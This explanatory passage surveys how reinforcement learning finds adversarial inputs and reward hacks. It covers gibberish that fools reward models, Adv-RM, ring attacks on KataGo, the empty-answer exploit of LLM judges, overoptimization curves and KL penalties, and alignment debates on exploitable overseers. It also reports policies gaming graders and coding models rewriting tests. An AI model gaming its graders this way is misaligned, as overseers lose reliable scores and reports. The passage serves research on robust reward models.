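A few bits can have a large effect when the detail comes from elsewhere, such as a random seed or a starting pattern. A 66-billion-weight model fine-tuned with MeZO can be stored as the original model plus one random seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers, which together take about 40 kilobytes. The seed regenerates every random direction, and the numbers record how far to move along each. Label-only image attacks such as DPAttack also rely on a good starting pattern, and a few dozen labels are often enough to adjust it.

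Pretraining supplies most of the detail in a language model's behaviour. Singling out a behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts takes only about seven bits, and those rollouts give the training algorithm successes to reinforce. The experiments mostly fit this account. MeZO needed prompts that made the task familiar, and Cho and Han's weakest model did not improve. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining needs large populations because it starts without existing skills, and that methods using a single pair of evaluations per step are unsuitable for it.

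The smallest Qwen model's result on Countdown fits this explanation less well. Evolution strategies raised its score from 0.1% to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO barely helped. Random changes to the weights can produce answers that the original model would almost never sample. But the model already knew some arithmetic, and its initial score of 0.1% may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, so the gain isn't clear evidence of a new skill.

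Counting bits doesn't rule out intricate adversarial inputs either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying one exact string of 100 tokens takes about 1,560 bits, well below the 90,000-bit limit of the GSM8K run. If many strings fool the grader, finding one of them takes fewer bits. The difficulty is that the policy has to sample such an answer before a reward can reinforce it. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 9% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 rollouts, unless rewards for partial versions of it have already made it more common.

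## Can reinforcement learning find adversarial inputs when that is its task?

Reinforcement learning can find adversarial inputs when researchers design the training to look for them. They have used it to fool reward models, image classifiers and a Go program that plays far better than any human. A policy learns only from the responses it samples, so in most of these experiments the researchers also helped the policy find errors, which ordinary reward training does not do.

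### Gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answers

Zhang and colleagues used gibberish to fool Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They trained a language model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from people's real conversations with a chatbot.

A language model represents each token as a number, and Zhang and colleagues created the fixed remapping between the two models by randomly shuffling these numbers once, before training. If the policy wrote "The dog ran home", the reward model might receive a scrap of program code, a Chinese character, half a German word and a bracket. Each token always became the same other token, so a change in the policy's wording had a consistent effect on the text that the reward model scored. GRPO used that score to adjust the probabilities of the policy's original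 tokens.

They tested the policy on 100 prompts from another dataset, with eight responses to each. As the mean score rose from −18.15 to 43.78, the number of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt rose from nine of 800 to all 800. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

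The experimenters tried a second remapping, in which one model produced the token numbers and the reward model's software looked them up in a different vocabulary. They ran both remappings against a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B.

| Reward model | Text it scored | Mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Llama-based | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
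| Llama-based | Trained policy, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% |
| Llama-based | Trained policy, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5's answers | 8.12 | – |
| Qwen-based | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Qwen-based | Trained policy, random shuffle | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Qwen-based | Trained policy, different vocabulary | 16.86 | 97.9% |

These reward models gave random tokens low scores, so they don't overrate nonsense in general. The policy had to find particular kinds of nonsense that they do overrate, and it started from text that the Llama-based model scored even lower than random tokens.

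Zhang and colleagues also scored truncated responses from the different-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based model. The mean score stayed below GPT-5's with up to 1,792 of the 2,048 tokens. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it from about 7 to more than 30. The researchers suggest that the high score depends on length, but something near the end of the responses could also be responsible. Scoring the last 256 tokens on their own would help distinguish these explanations.

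The remapping helps the search in two ways. It lets GRPO compare different pieces of nonsense, which an ordinary policy would hardly ever sample. It also makes exploiting the reward model's errors practically the only way for the policy to raise its score, because to send the reward model a good answer, the policy would have to write the nonsense text that the shuffle turns into that answer.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same settings without the remapping, so the study doesn't show how much the remapping mattered or whether a policy that starts from fluent answers would ever drift towards such text. They also didn't test whether a KL penalty would have stopped the attack, and they used only one random shuffle.

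### Using a second reward model to recognise poor answers

When a policy writes ordinary text, a high score may simply mean that the answer is good. A search for errors therefore needs some other sign that the answer is poor. Adv-RM, the method introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, gets this sign from a second reward model. The policy's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

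$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses. The constant $C$ is large enough to make any response below the threshold worse than any above it.

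The experimenters tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, a good answer that both models score at 2 gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A poor answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −3 gets 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. Once the target's score passes the threshold, nearly all the remaining reward comes from lowering the second model's score.

The method needed both parts of the rule to succeed on most prompts. In one set of tests, a large reward model stood in for human preferences, and an attack counted as successful only if the target scored the response above average while the stand-in scored it about two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. Without the heavier weight on the second model, it succeeded on 16.4%, and without the threshold, it never succeeded.

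The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial response above another answer but the judge ranked it below that answer. For comparison, they also trained a policy with ordinary reward training for three times the duration that gave the best results, and used its responses as attacks.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overlong ordinary training, human judges |
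|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% | 17.7% |

The human figures are based on about 50 pairs per method. Llama 405B's verdicts on the second row differ so much from the human ones that it was probably fooled by many of the same responses. The last column shows how much the goal matters, because the deliberate search succeeded three and a half to five times as often as training that simply went on too long.

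Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-weight Nemotron model gave them to text without punctuation. The 70-billion-weight Nemotron model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long answer. Zhang and colleagues classify the responses Adv-RM found as readable text. Most are, but the last example suggests that a policy can find some gibberish without a remapping if the reward favours it.

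A method based on disagreement cannot find errors that both reward models share. Also, disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with quality, as measured by the stand-in, was −0.05 among the starting model's responses and −0.70 among Adv-RM's.

The researchers also used the adversarial responses to train better reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each marking one of the starting model's answers as better than an adversarial one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. This suggests the deliberate search had found some of the errors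 that ordinary training would exploit.

However, the best performance reached in training rose only slightly, and the new model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting language models worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar. The two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training of a reward model and a policy.

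### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

If an attack fails after two rounds of retraining, the errors may be gone, or this search may just no longer find them. Attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, give reason to suspect that the errors remain. KataGo is also a good test because the rules of Go determine whether an attack has won, so no judge is needed.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. The best adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

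The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search gives limited protection. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

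The adversary got information from KataGo's network as well as from the result of each game. Before each move, it searched through about 600 continuations, and at the points where KataGo would move, the search queried KataGo's network for the likely reply. Wang and colleagues had no access to the network's weights or gradients, but they could submit any position to it. In a game of 250 moves, the adversary moves 125 times and makes about 75,000 steps of search, so one game gives it far more information than a win or loss alone. The adversary's network also learned side tasks, such as predicting which player would own each point of the board, so it could learn something from lost games too.

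An adversary with random initial weights would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so training would have almost no wins to reinforce. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum in which the adversary first played an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

Their first adversary found a simpler error. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too early and lose on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained again, this time against the patched program, they got the ring attack.

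One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The error is therefore a general misjudgement of a kind of position that a person can recognise and exploit, unlike the pixel patterns that fool image classifiers. Finding the attack took a search with access to KataGo's network, but a person can use it without that access.

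KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated network that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training that used about half as much computation as its original training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

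Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By December 2023, KataGo had more than twice as much practice on ring positions, but a new adversary still won 91% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. A further ring attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

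In the second defence, the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that adversary, repeating this for nine rounds. The final network beat every earlier adversary but lost to new ones. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move. The adversary won only 13% when it didn't search, so it depended heavily on querying its opponent's network during play. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that as well.

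Tseng and colleagues regard most of the successful attacks as versions of one idea. A person who has learned to defend against one ring attack can easily handle the others, but the retrained networks failed to generalise between them. Retraining did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more deeply.

During the nine rounds, three adversaries did poorly against the networks they had trained on. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat those networks, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three searches had got stuck. Adv-RM's search may also have got stuck after its second round. To show that a reward model is robust, researchers would have to attack it with other methods and more computation.

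### Agents that attack image classifiers

With image classifiers, we can compare reinforcement learning directly with other query attacks. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers. At each step, the agent saw the image, its correct label and the classifier's probabilities, and changed five colour values by up to 0.05 each. The change stayed only if it made the correct class less probable, in which case the agent's reward was the fall in the logarithm of that probability. The total Euclidean change could not exceed 0.3.

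Over 1,200 updates of the policy, the success rate rose by an average of 8.7% on a vision transformer, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on VGG-16. The number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The gains were modest because the agents were fairly good before training. The trained agent fooled VGG-16 on about 60% of images, so the untrained one must have fooled it on roughly half. Even randomly chosen changes produce a working attack if only the helpful ones are kept, much as in SimBA, and training only improves the choice of changes.

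The agents did about as well on images they had never seen as on the training images, which shows that they had learned a general method. With the same limit on perturbations, they succeeded more often than the bandit attack and HopSkipJump in all six tests, and more often than Square Attack in four. The paper's headline comparison, a success rate 17 percentage points higher than that of the best competing attack with 31% fewer queries, is less convincing because it comes from a second kind of agent that has no fixed limit on perturbations. In that test, its perturbations averaged 0.42 in size, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack.

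Query counts for such agents can also omit many of the queries an outsider would need. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), the agent decides at each step how many small patches of the image to distort and how many to restore. To guide this decision, the software measures how distorting each patch changes the correct class's probability. A 224-by-224 image has 12,544 patches of the size they used. The paper says this step takes little computation on a graphics processor, but an outsider would have to submit each altered image to the service as a separate query. Bakos and colleagues' traffic-sign agent doesn't need these extra queries, because it changes one pixel at a time and reads one answer.

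Reinforcement learning can also attack a single image without any earlier training. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, which starts a new policy for every image and stops when the label changes. The policy is a normal distribution over perturbations. A second, very small network learns from past queries to predict the reward of any perturbation, and the policy improves by following that network's gradient. For each query to the classifier, RIBA updates the small network 40 times and the policy 120 times. The small network is in effect a crude substitute for the classifier, built from the scores RIBA has received, and GRPO has no such component.

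On a CIFAR-10 network, RIBA needed 107 queries on average and Square Attack needed 147, and both succeeded on every image. On two ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average, although RIBA did better on the hardest images. RIBA's CIFAR-10 average rose from 107 queries to 579 when Krone and colleagues calculated the reward from the class probabilities instead of their logarithms.

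RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD, a white-box attack that uses exact gradients, had the same success rate with the same limit of 10,000 steps. Low success rates against this network are therefore probably due to a shortage of adversarial inputs within the budget rather than a lack of gradients.

### What pooling across prompts buys

The table compares the number of scores or queries in these searches with those in direct attacks on images.

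| Search | Feedback | Scores or queries per input | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, reward model | One score per response | 8 each time a prompt comes up | 512 per update, 80,000 per pass through the prompts |
| Adv-RM, reward models | Two scores per response | 4 each time a prompt comes up | 256 per update |
| Wang and colleagues, KataGo | Game result and KataGo's predicted replies | About 600 search steps per move | 2,223 GPU-days |
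| Domico and colleagues, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | All class probabilities | 315 on average for a success | The same, plus 1,200 training updates |
| RIBA, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | All class probabilities | 107 on average | The same |
| Square Attack, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All class scores | 78 on average | The same |
| NES, chosen label on ImageNet | All class scores | 11,550 in the median case | The same |
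| NES, chosen label on ImageNet | Top label only | 2.7 million in the median case | The same |

In one pass through the training prompts, Zhang and colleagues' policy received only eight scores per prompt, far fewer than the direct attacks used per image. The 80,000 scores in that pass would be enough for about seven NES attacks toward a chosen label, at the median number of queries per attack. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many passes they made, but even after several, the number of scores per prompt would still be low.

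A few scores per prompt can be enough because the same policy is trained on all the prompts. When gibberish works on one prompt, the policy becomes more likely to produce it for the others. After training, the policy needs no more feedback to generate adversarial inputs.

Suppose that training takes $T$ queries and that each of $N$ later inputs takes another $q$. The cost per input is then

$$\frac{T}{N}+q$$

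If a single pass of 80,000 scores were enough and each later attack took one response, attacking 100 prompts would take an average of 801 queries per prompt, and attacking 10,000 would take nine. Each query also takes more work than in an image attack, because the policy has to write up to 2,048 tokens for each score, or up to about 164 million tokens in a full pass.

The classifier agents gained much less from pooling. On unseen CIFAR-10 images, Domico and colleagues' agent needed 315 queries per successful attack on ResNet-50, only 20 fewer than Square Attack, though its success rate was also six percentage points higher. If training had taken a million queries, the attacker would need 50,000 successful attacks to save as many queries as training used.

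This is probably because pooling helps only with errors that many inputs share. The perturbation that fools a classifier depends heavily on the photograph and must stay within a small size limit. The policy attacking the reward models had no such limit. It could replace the whole response, and similar gibberish worked across prompts. KataGo's games all start from the same empty board, so the adversary could reuse one strategy.

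## Does ordinary reward training find adversarial inputs, and what prevents it?

Ordinary reward training sometimes finds adversarial inputs even when nobody is looking for them. Most of the documented ones are texts that the policy was already fairly likely to write, such as padded answers or empty introductions. Stranger ones are harder to find because the policy has to sample an exploit before a reward can reinforce it, and because the KL penalty subtracts a lot from the reward for long stretches of unlikely text.

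### A judge that accepted empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that went wrong. They used REINFORCE to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with known answers, sampling four responses per question. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response. It read the question, the reference answer and the response, then returned YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0.

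During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest with a similar opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge passed about 90% of these responses.

The same judge was reliable on ordinary answers. On 500 responses graded by people, its agreement with the human grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. A developer who tested the judge on typical responses would have had no reason to distrust it.

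Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. The table shows how often some of these judges marked an empty response as correct.

| Judge | "Thought process:" on GSM8K | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average over ten empty responses and five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 87.8% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 86.5% | 88.7% | 80.6% |
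| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, paying little attention to the response. A test on GSM8K supports this for mathematics. Removing the question from the 72B judge's prompt reduced its average error rate on the empty responses from 87.6% to zero. But on a dataset of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts made the judge slightly worse on GSM8K.

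Zhao and colleagues built the repaired judge by adding the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions to the training data, labelled as wrong answers. The ten test responses were not among them, so the judge had learned something more general than rejecting specific phrases. But ten fixed phrases are a weaker test than a new search for inputs that fool the judge, as KataGo's developers found when retrained adversaries beat their patched program.

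The policy found the exploit even though its reward was pass-or-fail, which gives no credit for getting close. The exploit was probably easy to find, because "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a solution and the policy only had to stop there. The run sampled about 120,000 responses, so even a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared about 12 times. Many similar phrases also work. For example, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K questions.

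### What happens when training goes on too long

Most exploits develop more gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and optimized policies against those. As policy training continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell.

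If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run that lasts 2.7 times as long as the best one loses everything it gained.

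Larger reward models were harder to exploit, but policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was about the same. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the larger policy did not appear to be better at exploiting the grader.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects for both quality and noise, so only half of each gain in score is real, but true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. A rule such as "longer answers are better" may hold in the training data and fail for answers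 longer than any in it. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the grader, which theirs were not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The formula fitted quality, as measured by GPT-4's comparisons, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Overoptimization therefore doesn't depend on policy gradients, and a bias towards long answers is only part of the cause.

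A falling gold score doesn't show that any single response is badly wrong. In the Adv-RM tests, human judges judged that about a fifth of the responses from ordinary training that ran too long had fooled the reward model.

### Readable exploits and gibberish

Most known exploits are things a person can read and understand. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort them by what the policy exploits:

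- surface features of the text, such as length, flattery and formatting
- the gap between an answer and the reasoning behind it, for instance when a model invents a justification for a guess
- weaknesses of a particular judge
- the surroundings of the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass

None of the typical patterns they list is gibberish. "Thought Process:" exploits a weakness in a judge. It is readable but has no content, so it falls somewhere between a padded answer and the nonsense that Zhang and colleagues' policy learned to write.

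Reward training sometimes produces gibberish that nobody asked for. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) examined reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Language models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights learned to produce nonsensical text or pointless extra steps, since a reward for every step encourages adding more of them. The remedies were to clip the step scores and calculate the reward so that its total stayed bounded. Similarly, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when Qiu and colleagues rewarded brevity. In both cases, the developers had added something easy to exploit to the reward, and simple changes to the training helped.

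Anyone who looks at a sample of responses will notice gibberish, but a readable exploit, such as a flattering or confidently wrong answer, may fool human raters as well as the reward model. More human feedback could then make the problem worse. Although gibberish more closely resembles the patterns that fool image classifiers, readable exploits are probably the greater danger in ordinary training.

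### How rare an exploit can be

Training on 512 responses per step, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives these waiting times for an exploit that the policy samples by chance:

| Probability per response | Average wait for the first sample | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 steps | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,000 steps | 40% |
| 1 in 100 million | 195,000 steps | 0.5% |

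Sampling an exploit once may not be enough. If a single update doubled the probability of the rarest exploit in the table, the policy would still take about 98,000 steps to sample it again. An image attacker who sees only labels can avoid this wait by starting from a picture that already has the wrong label, but a policy has to produce its own first success.

A graded reward can help training find an exploit sooner by rewarding partial versions of it. Suppose an exploit needs four features, and each appears independently in 1% of responses. All four then appear together in 1 in 100 million responses. If the reward is given only for the full combination, the exploit takes about 195,000 steps to appear. But about five responses in every batch have any given feature, so if each feature raises the score a little on its own, training can make all four common and eventually produce the exploit.

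Pass-or-fail grading can still reward gradual improvements to an exploit. If a partial exploit gets past the judge on 5% of questions and an improved version on 10%, training on many questions will favour the improved version.

The score also has to rise along the way to an adversarial input for training to find it. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked scored random tokens well below GPT-5's answers. If a policy that writes good answers drifts slightly towards nonsense, it will probably lose reward, and training will push it back. Certain kinds of gibberish score very high, but the policy would have to get through this low-scoring region to reach them. In that experiment, the token scrambling made the policy write nonsense from the start.

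These calculations assume that a model finds an exploit by chance. A model that knows about a weakness in its grader may try it deliberately or imitate what it has read, which can raise the probability from practically zero to something training can reinforce. Anthropic used this to save time in its November 2025 study of reward hacking, first teaching its model about the hacks so that it would try them. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens after a model discovers a hack than of how often ordinary training would discover one. The exploration limit should also protect graders less as models learn more about how developers train and test them.

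### What the KL penalty does

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the overoptimization formula.) The best possible policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

so each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns one point more than every other response. With a coefficient of 0.2, the best policy uses it 1.5% of the time. Halving the coefficient to 0.1 raises that to 69%. The penalty can therefore go from effective to nearly useless over a small range of settings.

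A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' run. If one in a million of the starting model's responses was just "Thought Process:", a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8, from the starting model. Multiplied by 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.14 points of reward. A policy that had been passing half the questions gains about 0.4 points by switching to an answer that passes 90% of the time. The run also normalized its rewards, so the actual trade-off was somewhat different, but the penalty was small because the exploit was so short.

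A KL penalty would probably have made Zhang and colleagues' attack, which used long gibberish, much harder. Their policy was trained without one, and its responses of up to 2,048 tokens scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. At a coefficient of 0.01, a penalty would cancel that advantage if the KL divergence exceeded 2,630, or about 1.3 per token over 2,048 tokens. This happens if the starting model typically gives each token less than about 28% of the probability that the policy gives it. Most gibberish should easily meet that condition, but repeated strings may not, because a language model gives a high probability to nonsense that has already appeared ten times.

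In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the small reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the starting model without steering it away from the grader's errors.

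A penalty can also fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rare only slowly as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that if large errors become rare quickly (a light tail), loosening the penalty allows the best policy to become arbitrarily useful.

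For example, suppose the probability that the reward overrates a response by at least $x$ points is $1/x^2$. Errors of 10,000 points or more then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least 100 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.13. Errors of a million points are rarer, but a policy that produces them 0.1% of the time gains 1,000 points with a divergence of 0.02. The second policy earns more reward with a smaller KL penalty, yet under either policy at least 99% of responses are no better than before.

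With a light tail, this trick requires a large divergence. Suppose the probability of an error of at least $x$ points is $e^{-x}$. Producing errors of 10,000 points 1% of the time then raises the average reward by about 100 points and gives a divergence of about 100, so each extra point of average reward requires about one unit of divergence.

Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that existing reward models score highly, and found results consistent with light tails. This makes the catastrophic case less likely for the models they tested, but other sources of reward could behave differently. A light tail doesn't prevent the ordinary decline that Gao and colleagues observed, probably because a real reward model's errors are not independent of quality. A heavy tail guarantees only that a disastrous policy exists, and training still has to sample a response with a probability of 1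 in 100 million before it can move towards that policy.

### Does the danger come from maximizing a grader?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that adversarial inputs are mainly a threat to AI systems in which one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the whole system aims for the highest possible grade. Such a system is in effect searching for plans that fool its own grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a proposer of similar intelligence.

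Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. Deceiving her is as good as working for a child who cares only about her verdict, but achieves nothing for one who cares about working hard. The second child can still judge plans and choose between them, but has no reason to search for one that the child's own judgement overrates. Turner concludes that an AI with good values doesn't need a grader that is correct about every possible plan.

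Turner says this argument does not cover training rewards, and updates can reinforce an exploit even if the policy does not aim at the reward. His argument is therefore more about what a trained agent does with new plans than about what training reinforces. It applies more directly to best-of-$n$ sampling, where a system generates many responses and outputs the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with this method too.

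People who share Turner's view extend it to training by using a version of the exploration limit. They argue that an agent that never makes counterfeit money in training is never rewarded for it, so it has no reason to learn to value counterfeiting. Critics reply that training can reinforce a small error that later grows into a large one. If a grader slightly overvalues blue diamonds, the agent may learn to favour blueness, and may start painting diamonds when it finds a bucket of blue paint. The critics seem right that an agent's first exploit need not be its worst. How often small exploits grow this way is an empirical question, and the overoptimization curves don't measure it.

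Critics also doubt that developers can avoid searching for highly rated plans. Planning is useful, and a system that searches harder may outperform one that doesn't. Turner answers that sensible planners consider only a few plans and avoid search methods they expect to fool them. People plan roughly like this, but they still join cults and fall for scams, so limiting the search reduces the risk of being fooled but doesn't remove it.

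### Can corrective feedback keep up?

FAR.AI expects policies to exploit learned overseers because it thinks nearly all current machine-learning systems have exploitable errors, including ones as strong as KataGo. In its essay on vulnerable systems, it considers an overseer safer if it only checks the finished model, since the model then gets no reward for fooling the overseer. Some pressure to fool it returns if developers use the results to choose between training runs. Imitation learning is also safer, because the model is rewarded for matching examples rather than for getting a high score. FAR.AI concedes that the adversary may be a crude optimizer, which fits the evidence from ordinary training, where most exploits are simple.

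Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI who also worked on the KataGo attack, discussed the problem with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt argued that exploiting a reward model need not ruin training if people keep correcting the model. When a policy finds an error, human raters mark the bad responses down, and developers retrain the reward model. Whether this is practical depends on sample efficiency, meaning how much feedback the corrections require. Greenblatt was optimistic because training from human feedback already works with a reasonable amount of data and improves as models grow.

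Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary training from human feedback. In the worst case, he thought, the policy would move from one adversarial input to another without ever becoming useful, which would be a failure but probably not a dangerous one. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of what correction can achieve. If developers split a run into $k$ equal parts and retrain the reward model before each one, the gold score becomes

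$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The peak then lies $k$ times as far from the starting policy and is $k$ times as high. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good for the new policy as the original was for the old one, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when $k$ is large. Experiments on deliberate attacks have had mixed results. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, while KataGo kept losing to new adversaries after nine rounds.

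Gleave thought the problem could be large even if it was one of sample efficiency. Fixing exploitable overseers might, for example, make the amount of feedback needed grow linearly with task difficulty rather than exponentially. He also doubted that current methods were as efficient as they looked. GPT-4 and the Claude models of the time behaved much better than models that merely imitate internet text, but he considered that a low bar. Developers also tend to publicize the tasks on which human feedback works. Where it works badly, commercial pressure may lead them to switch to a less reliable measure of success.

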